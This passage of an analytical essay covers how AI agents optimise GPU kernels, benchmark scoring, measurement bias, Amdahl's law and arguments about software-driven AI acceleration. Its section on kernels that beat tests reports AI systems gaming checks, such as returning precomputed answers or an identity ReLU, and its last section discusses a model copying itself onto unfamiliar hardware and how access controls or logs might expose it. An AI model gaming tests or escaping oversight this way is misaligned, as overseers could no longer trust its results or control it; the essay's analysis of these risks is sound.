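score = (baseline − bound) ÷ ((kernel − bound) + (baseline − bound))

If the bound is 50 microseconds and the baseline takes 100, a kernel scores 0.5 if it takes 100 microseconds, 0.67 if it takes 75, 0.91 if it takes 55, and 1 if it reaches the bound. A kernel that gives wrong answers scores 0.

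When Lin and colleagues introduced the benchmark in March 2026, kernels by NVIDIA's own agent had a median score of 0.732 against a baseline of plain PyTorch. They planned to make the agent's kernels the new baseline, so a score of 0.5 now means matching code that an agent has already optimised.

On 11 November 2026, CompoundingKernel led three of the benchmark's four public leaderboards. At the end of October, ForgeKernel had led the fourth, which covers 26 problems from running language models. The table gives Qu and colleagues' results, with the benchmark's own figures for a kernel that reaches the bound.

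| Board | Problems | Mean score | Speed compared with baseline | Speed of a perfect kernel compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 94 | 0.823 | 4.04× | about 10× |
| Combined operations | 82 | 0.819 | 3.62× | about 10× |
| Low-precision formats | 33 | 0.910 | 9.19× | about 38× |

Dividing the last column by the one before it shows that the leading kernels still take roughly 2.5 to 4 times as long as the bound. The low-precision board has the largest remaining gap but also the highest score, because its baseline is so slow. If the baseline takes 38 times as long as the bound, a kernel that takes four times as long as the bound scores 0.925. Some of the gap probably can't be closed, since the bounds may be too loose, but nobody knows how much.

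### When a search stops improving

A search can stop finding faster kernels before it reaches the peak. CompoundingKernel's search made between 73 and 85 per cent of its progress on each board in the first 15 per cent of its running time, and then improved more and more slowly. Rival teams overtook it for a while on all three boards, so its published kernels were evidently not the fastest possible.

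A search can escape a plateau by working through much slower kernels, as the JustGoal run on linear attention did. On one low-precision problem, CompoundingKernel had a kernel 9.71 times as fast as the baseline. An agent replaced part of it with code for a newer kind of matrix instruction, and the speed fell to 1.52 times the baseline. Two versions later the speed was 13.97 times the baseline, and it eventually reached 27.36 times. Qu and colleagues found that for 75 of the 235 problems, the search had at some step built on a kernel at least 10 per cent slower than its best at the time.

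Different searches also stall at different points. *KernelArc* (2026) describes one SOL-ExecBench problem on which a single agent got stuck at a score of 0.441 after undoing several changes in a row, while a group of agents with different strategies reached 0.546. CompoundingKernel, with far more computing power, finished at 0.96 times the baseline's speed on what appears to be the same problem. Unless NVIDIA had changed the baseline in the meantime, a kernel faster than CompoundingKernel's already existed.

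A model also cannot tell whether a kernel is finished just by looking at it. In the study that tested the 12 tile configurations, a language model was asked to improve 11 working kernels and achieved no total speedup over two rounds. It returned one kernel unchanged even though that kernel ran 67 times slower than the baseline.

### Timings that mislead

Comparing a kernel with a bound, or with another kernel, depends on accurate timing. Averaging many runs reduces random noise, but it doesn't remove bias, because every run in the same setup is wrong in the same way. *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!* (Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues, 2009) tested whether a compiler's highest optimisation level makes programs faster than the level below it. For some programs, changing the total length of the system's environment variables was enough to change the answer. These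 variables hold settings such as the user's name and have nothing to do with the computation, but they sit in memory next to the program's working data, so a longer name can shift that data to addresses that suit the processor better or worse. Linking the program's parts in a different order had similar effects.

They recommended measuring in many different setups, chosen at random. An AI system can easily do this, but it has to know that the problem exists. Near the peak, where a good change may gain only 1 or 2 per cent, a measurement bias of a few per cent can determine which kernel the system keeps.

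On a GPU, clock speed is an obvious source of bias. SOL-ExecBench locks the B200's clock at 1,500 MHz and calculates its bounds for that speed. It also clears the cache before each timed run and moves the inputs to new addresses. CompoundingKernel's agents timed their kernels on machines that could run at up to 1,965 MHz. A kernel limited by arithmetic speed that reached 90 per cent of the peak at 1,965 MHz would appear to reach 118 per cent of the peak calculated for 1,500 MHz. Qu and colleagues corrected for the difference when they chose which kernels to submit, but the correction was only approximate because the ratio between the two machines' timings varied from kernel to kernel.

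### Kernels that beat the test

A search for high scores also finds flaws in the test, as Chun's agents did with their shortcuts in the RNGD competition. In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system of language models that wrote CUDA kernels, and reported speedups of 10 to 100 times over PyTorch. Within days, outside programmers found that some of the fastest kernels had exploited a flaw in the checks. The test computed the right answer first and left it in memory, so a kernel could return that answer without doing any work. Sakana acknowledged the problem and revised its results. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists the same trick among several that have been observed, along with CUDA kernels that a model writes but never calls.

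Tests can also let wrong answers through. KernelBench accepts a result if each number is within a fixed distance of the correct one, 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers. One problem turns each row of numbers into shares that add up to 1. The rows are so long that the largest correct share is 0.000004, so a kernel that returned only zeros would pass.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, recounted KernelBench results for seven language models. The best of them, GPT-5.5, averaged 1.43 times PyTorch's speed under the usual rules, but only 0.88 times in the recount. They had made two changes:

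- **A fairer baseline.** By default, PyTorch does not use the GPU's fast matrix units for 32-bit numbers, although one setting turns them on at little cost in accuracy. With that setting on, GPT-5.5's average on problems that combine operations fell from 1.67 to 0.88.
- **More varied inputs.** The usual test numbers all lie between 0 and 1. For ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned its input unchanged, and it scored a speedup of 374 times. Adding negative, larger and smaller inputs lowered the average on single operations from 1.37 to 1.17, and the fairer baseline then lowered it to 0.90.

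The models had five tries at each kernel, each written in one go without running the code, so the recount is weak evidence of what agents can do. It does show that whether a kernel counts as "faster than PyTorch" can depend on a single setting.

A good bound helps to catch cheats. A real ReLU kernel has to read every number and write every result, and PyTorch's version is probably already limited by memory bandwidth, so an honest speedup of 374 times is physically impossible. Lin and colleagues treat any kernel that beats the bound as a sign that either the bound is wrong or the kernel is cheating. But many cheats don't beat the bound. They rejected 589 submissions from their own agents, or 14.5 per cent, most often for doing the arithmetic in a less precise format than the problem required, which can make a kernel faster while keeping it within the bound.

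A kernel that doesn't exploit the test can also pass it and still be wrong on other inputs. On one problem, the fastest kernel early in CompoundingKernel's search ran at 5.73 times the baseline's speed and passed all the official tests, but its rounding errors were too large on some other input sizes. Fixing it reduced the speed to 4.17 times the baseline's. The search continued from the fixed version and eventually reached 15.20 times.

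### Distance from a justified bound

Human experts can rarely prove that their kernels are optimal either. NVIDIA's agents improved even on attention kernels that experts had heavily tuned. An AI system's lack of such a proof is therefore not evidence that it optimises worse than an engineer.

A system can still work out the most it could gain from further optimisation by comparing the time of its best strictly tested kernel with a lower bound that it can justify. The fastest possible time lies between the two. If the invented model takes 3.3 ms a token and its bound is 3 ms, the system can reasonably stop. If the model takes 12 ms, the system cannot tell whether the kernel could be four times faster or no kernel can reach the bound. It can then look for a faster kernel, or for a reason to raise the bound, such as a cache too small to avoid fetching the same data repeatedly.

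Measurement can also help estimate the bound. Chun's agents, for example, timed programs that only moved a kernel's weights. A minimum time measured this way is more realistic than one calculated from a data sheet, but it is less certain, because a better program for moving the weights might take less time.

A system needs to know many details of a chip to write a fast kernel for it, but it needs only the chip's arithmetic rate and memory bandwidth to calculate a first bound on the kernel's speed. If nobody has published these figures, the system can estimate them with microbenchmarks.

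## How much a better fit to fixed hardware adds

If a system has learned its chip and its kernels now run close to the bound, the gain depends on how slow the old kernels were and how much of the system's work consists of running kernels.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl argued that speeding up one part of a job helps little if the job spends most of its time on other parts. Amdahl was writing about parallel processors, but the rule applies to kernels too. If one part takes up a fraction p of the running time and becomes s times as fast, the whole job speeds up by a factor of:

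1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Suppose a program spends 60 per cent of its time running kernels and the rest loading data and waiting for other machines. If the kernels run twice as fast, the whole program runs 1 ÷ (0.4 + 0.3) = 1.43 times as fast. Doubling the kernels' speed again makes the program 1.82 times as fast as it was originally. Even if the kernels took no time, the program would be only 2.5 times as fast, because the other 40 per cent of the original running time would remain.

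A language model that is only producing tokens gains more, since it spends nearly all its time in kernels. If kernels take 95 per cent of the time and become ten times as fast, the model becomes 6.9 times as fast. But producing tokens may be a small part of a larger task. If an agent spends nine days of a ten-day project waiting for experiments and replies, it will still need just over nine days with the faster model.

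AlphaEvolve, an optimisation system from Google DeepMind, had a similar result in practice. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that a programmer gives the system instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that scores new versions. Language models then propose changes to the code, and only the best correct versions go back into the pool from which the system draws its examples. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had found a better rule for choosing tile sizes in a matrix-multiplication kernel used to train Google's Gemini language models. The kernel ran 23 per cent faster on average, but Gemini's training time fell by only 1 per cent. By Amdahl's law, the kernel had probably taken up about 5 per cent of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that.

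AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so Gemini helped speed up the training of its successors. Saving 1 per cent of a very expensive training run is worth a lot of money, but it barely speeds up the next round of improvement.

Laboratories also publish much larger figures in system cards, the documents that describe their tests of a new model. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to speed up the training of a smaller one. Claude Mythos 5 achieved a 69.61-fold speedup, according to Data Science Dojo's summary of the system card. A gain that large is possible only if the starting code is very slow, and no laboratory would knowingly train a large model with code that slow. By Amdahl's law, the parts that Mythos 5 did not speed up can have taken at most 1.4 per cent of the original time. Unless Mythos 5 also found a way to do less computation, the original code ran at less than a sixty-ninth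 of the speed the hardware allowed.

Expert code leaves much less room for improvement. The attention kernel that reached 35 per cent of the H100's peak could have become at most 2.9 times as fast, and FlashFormer, which reached 82 per cent of the rated bandwidth, at most 1.2 times as fast. There is often more room on an unfamiliar chip. The agents working on FuriosaAI's RNGD, for example, achieved a 9.3-fold speedup. In either case, a system can make the gain only once per chip, and further work on kernels adds almost nothing until the chip or the computation changes.

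### Better algorithms on the same chip

A better algorithm changes the computation, so the old bound no longer applies. In the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public competition, people train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy on eight H100s as fast as they can. The first program took 45 minutes in May 2024, and by early 2025 the record was about 3 minutes. Some of this gain came from faster kernels, and much of the rest came from training methods that needed less text to reach the same accuracy.

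AI models are now good at this kind of work. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, tests them on the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of the competition. Claude Mythos 5.2 did well on it, which was one of the main reasons METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR was uncertain whether Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, but thought it unlikely.

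Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) collects estimates of how quickly AI software becomes more efficient, meaning that it needs less computing power for the same performance:

| Type of AI | Time for efficiency to double |
|---|---|
| Image recognition, training (2012–2019) | 16 months |
| Translation, training | 4 to 6 months |
| Language models, training (2012–2023) | about 8 months (range 5 to 14) |
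| Language models, running (since late 2021) | about 3.6 months |

The last figure measures cost, so it includes the effects of cheaper chips and lower profit margins. Forethought settles on roughly 6 months for both training and running language models.

At that rate, algorithms become ten times as efficient in about 20 months, which is the same gain that perfect kernels would give a system running at a tenth of its chip's peak. For a system that takes 2.5 times as long as the bound, like the better kernels on NVIDIA's benchmark, perfect kernels would equal about 8 months of ordinary progress in algorithms. Algorithms can keep improving after kernels no longer can, but this isn't guaranteed. Forethought also cites a survey of algorithms outside AI in which close to half of the families showed essentially no gain on large problems over several decades.

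A laboratory can use greater efficiency to train a larger and more capable model on the same chips. Forethought suspects that new capabilities have mattered even more than efficiency. Its example is training with human feedback, which turned programs that only continued a text into useful assistants, a change that better kernels could not have produced.

*Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) uses chimpanzees to illustrate the difference between speed and ability, since they will never build even a chimp-level AI, however long they work. Hall wonders whether a sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 would only get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 would keep improving itself. Nobody knows whether such a threshold exists or where it would lie.

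### Software progress that feeds on itself

Forethought argues that AI progress could accelerate with no new chips at all. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. AI systems become able to do all the work of AI research.
2. Laboratories can then run many times more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, so progress speeds up at once.
3. Better software makes the automated researchers more capable or lets more of them run on the same chips, and they improve the software further.
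4. Meanwhile the easy improvements run out, and each new one takes more work.

Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on which of the last two effects is stronger. The usual measure is r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles. If doubling software efficiency also doubles the rate of research, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long as the one before.

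With r at 1.2, that factor is 0.89, so each doubling takes less time than the last. With r at 0.8, it is 1.19, so each takes longer. If the first doubling takes a month, ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times as efficient, take about 6 months with r at 1.2 and about 25 months with r at 0.8.

Forethought estimated the balance from historical data. Software efficiency has probably grown faster than the research effort behind it, which implies an r above 1. In a later 2025 paper for Forethought, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden gave a central guess for r of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They thought it about 60 per cent likely that such a feedback loop would produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about 20 per cent likely that it would produce more than ten. Since r could easily be below 1, the historical data don't settle the question.

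### Experiments need chips

The main objection is that AI research requires experiments as well as thinking, and a fixed number of chips limits how many experiments a laboratory can run. If it had a thousand times as many automated researchers, they might spend most of their time waiting for chips.

Economists often describe this kind of dependence with a formula in which L is the amount of research labour, K is the computing power available for experiments, and both equal 1 today. With equal weights, the pace of research is:

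(½ × L^ρ + ½ × K^ρ)^(1 ÷ ρ)

The number ρ measures how easily labour can replace computing power. At ρ = −1 the formula becomes Amdahl's law, with thinking as the half of the work that gets faster. The table shows the factor by which research would speed up if K stayed at 1.

| ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
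| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0 (as a limit) | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |

So the dispute depends largely on a number that is hard to measure. In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate it from a decade of data on four leading laboratories. One version of their model implied that researchers and computing power replace each other easily, but the other, which accounted for the growing size of the leading models, implied that they hardly do. Four laboratories are a small sample, and none of them has ever had a thousand times as many researchers as usual, so such data provide little evidence about the right-hand side of the table.

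Forethought accepts that limited computing power would slow progress, but replies that more efficient algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. The same chips can then run more experiments, which amounts to raising K. Training each new generation of models can also take months, and Forethought similarly replies that more efficient training can shorten the runs. But a laboratory that uses an efficiency gain to finish sooner cannot use the same gain to train a larger model.

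Faster kernels also raise K, so they help most when computing power is the bottleneck. With ρ = −0.4 and a thousand times today's labour, the pace of research rises from 4.9 to 9.3 times today's if better kernels double the number of experiments the chips can run. The same improvement would do little for a laboratory short of ideas. Better kernels can raise K only until they approach the bound, whereas more efficient algorithms could keep raising it for longer.

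### What METR found at Anthropic

Between August and October 2026, a team from METR spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the results. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if other laboratories' models are included. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of it to help from AI. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

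AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, which is a broader claim than a finding about well-defined tasks. METR also discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check most of the reasoning.

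The study does not directly test a software-only feedback loop, because nobody held Anthropic's hardware constant. But it is evidence against the strongest form of the compute objection, that extra research labour adds almost nothing. If METR is right, AI assistance has already sped up research considerably, well before full automation.

People who study these risks disagree about how close the danger is. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 did not trigger the Autonomy Threat Model 2 threshold, citing METR's estimate of the speedup as one reason.

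### Buying or designing better hardware

A system that has reached its chip's limit can also look for more chips. John Storrs Hall thought a lone AI should do this from the start. In his 2009 essay for the Foresight Institute, *Singularity, part 3*, he supposed that 30,000 people were working on the science behind AI, and that together they improved it as fast as chips were improving under Moore's law. By the essay's figures, that was about 60 per cent a year, compounded continuously. One human-level AI would add a thirty-thousandth of that, or 0.002 per cent a year. Hall argued that it would do much better to work as an accountant and spend its salary on new hardware. It might get better at designing chips, but so would Intel, so it would always be better off buying them.

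Hall's reasoning also applies to kernels. Suppose an AI system spends $10,000 to make its kernels twice as fast, on chips that rent for $2 an hour. Each chip running the new kernels saves the rent of a second chip, so the work pays for itself after 5,000 chip-hours. That would take five hours on a thousand chips but about seven months on one chip, in which case the system might as well rent a second.

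The argument is weaker for many copies of an AI than for one. Hall also imagined all 30,000 researchers resigning in favour of AI copies and using their salaries to rent computers for them. If hardware and software each improve at the rate of Moore's law, the copies do the work of 11 times as many people after two years and of about 5 billion people after ten. Hall called this an upper bound, because growth usually levels off and the slowest-improving part holds back the rest. It no longer looks like an upper bound, because Hall's figures imply that software efficiency doubles about every 14 months, while Forethought's figure for language models is 6 months, with human researchers doing most of the work.

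Alexey Turchin, a writer on AI risk, lists six levels on which a system could improve: its hardware, its learning, its code, its goals, the number of copies it runs, and other resources such as money. Turchin expects diminishing returns on every level but argues that gains on different levels multiply. In hardware, for example, faster processors might bring a gain of 2 to 5 times, using more processors 100 to 1,000 times, and specialised accelerators another 100 to 1,000 times. Turchin estimates a possible total gain of at least 2 × 10³⁰ times across all six levels.

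That total deserves little weight, since it multiplies many rough guesses and assumes that the gains don't interfere with one another. For example, a thousand times as many chips will do much less than a thousand times the work if they spend most of their time exchanging data. But Turchin is right on the more modest point that a system may have plenty of other improvements to make after it has run out of improvements to its kernels.

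AI systems have also begun to help design hardware. Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to simplify a circuit for a future TPU, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models designed three working electronic devices from scratch. The start-up Architect Labs went further in August 2026 with its Redwood accelerator. Two people wrote the specification, and the company's AI system then produced the circuit design, tests, firmware and kernels in under two weeks.

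So far Redwood runs only on an FPGA, the kind of rewirable chip that Thompson used, at a clock speed of 250 MHz. Architect Labs advertises that Redwood has 1.75 times the throughput of NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and similar devices, at a little over half the power. This compares measurements of NVIDIA's finished product with a projection of how Redwood would perform if Samsung manufactured it. Such a projection has to assume a memory system as well as a circuit. For a model that serves one user at a time, a mistake about the memory could matter more than one about the arithmetic units.

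Still, Redwood shows how an AI could avoid the problem of an unfamiliar chip, because the system that designed the circuit also wrote the kernels for it. Architect Labs says that going from a changed specification to working hardware takes under 48 hours in most cases. That speed depends on using an FPGA, and getting past the FPGA's limits requires manufacturing a chip, which normally takes months.

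### Whether unfamiliar hardware makes a system safer

A hardware bound limits how many tokens a system can produce in an hour, which is a poor guide to how much harm it could do. Even at a slow 30 ms a token, the invented model produces 33 tokens a second, roughly ten times as fast as a person speaks. Running a dangerously capable system at a tenth of the possible speed may not make it safe, and in many harmful plans, most of the time would be spent waiting for people or physical processes.

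Not knowing the chip could still delay a system in some situations. Someone might steal a model and be able to run it only on accelerators that lack good kernels, or a model might copy itself onto such machines. If it needed a lot of computation quickly, for instance to find security flaws before they are fixed, running at a tenth of the speed could make it finish too late. The delay would last longest on a chip unlike any the model knows, with no manual or compiler, if the chip's owner did not let the model run or time its own code.

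Few real situations are like that. The most common accelerators are NVIDIA's, which models already know well, and makers of other chips generally publish manuals and compilers because they want customers to write software for those chips. With such help, the best agents have taken between several hours and about two weeks to write fast kernels. In the meantime, a system can run at reduced speed, or make up for slow kernels by using more chips if it can get them.

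Withholding the manual would not add much protection. Apple published almost nothing about its Neural Engine, and programmers worked out how to use it anyway, in one case with a language model's help. Controlling who can run code on the chips is a stronger measure, because a system cannot measure or use a chip it has no access to. Access controls also give owners who keep logs a chance to notice an agent that is learning a new chip, since it may run thousands of short timing programs and cause many crashes. Turchin similarly argues that a large order for chips might expose an AI that was trying to stay hidden.

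Better software also weakens rules based on hardware. Forethought points out that most proposals for governing AI rely on tracking chips or on thresholds for the computation used in training. Faster kernels weaken a limit on the number of chips, because the same chips do more work, but they do not affect a threshold that counts operations. More efficient algorithms weaken both, because they produce an equally capable model with fewer operations.
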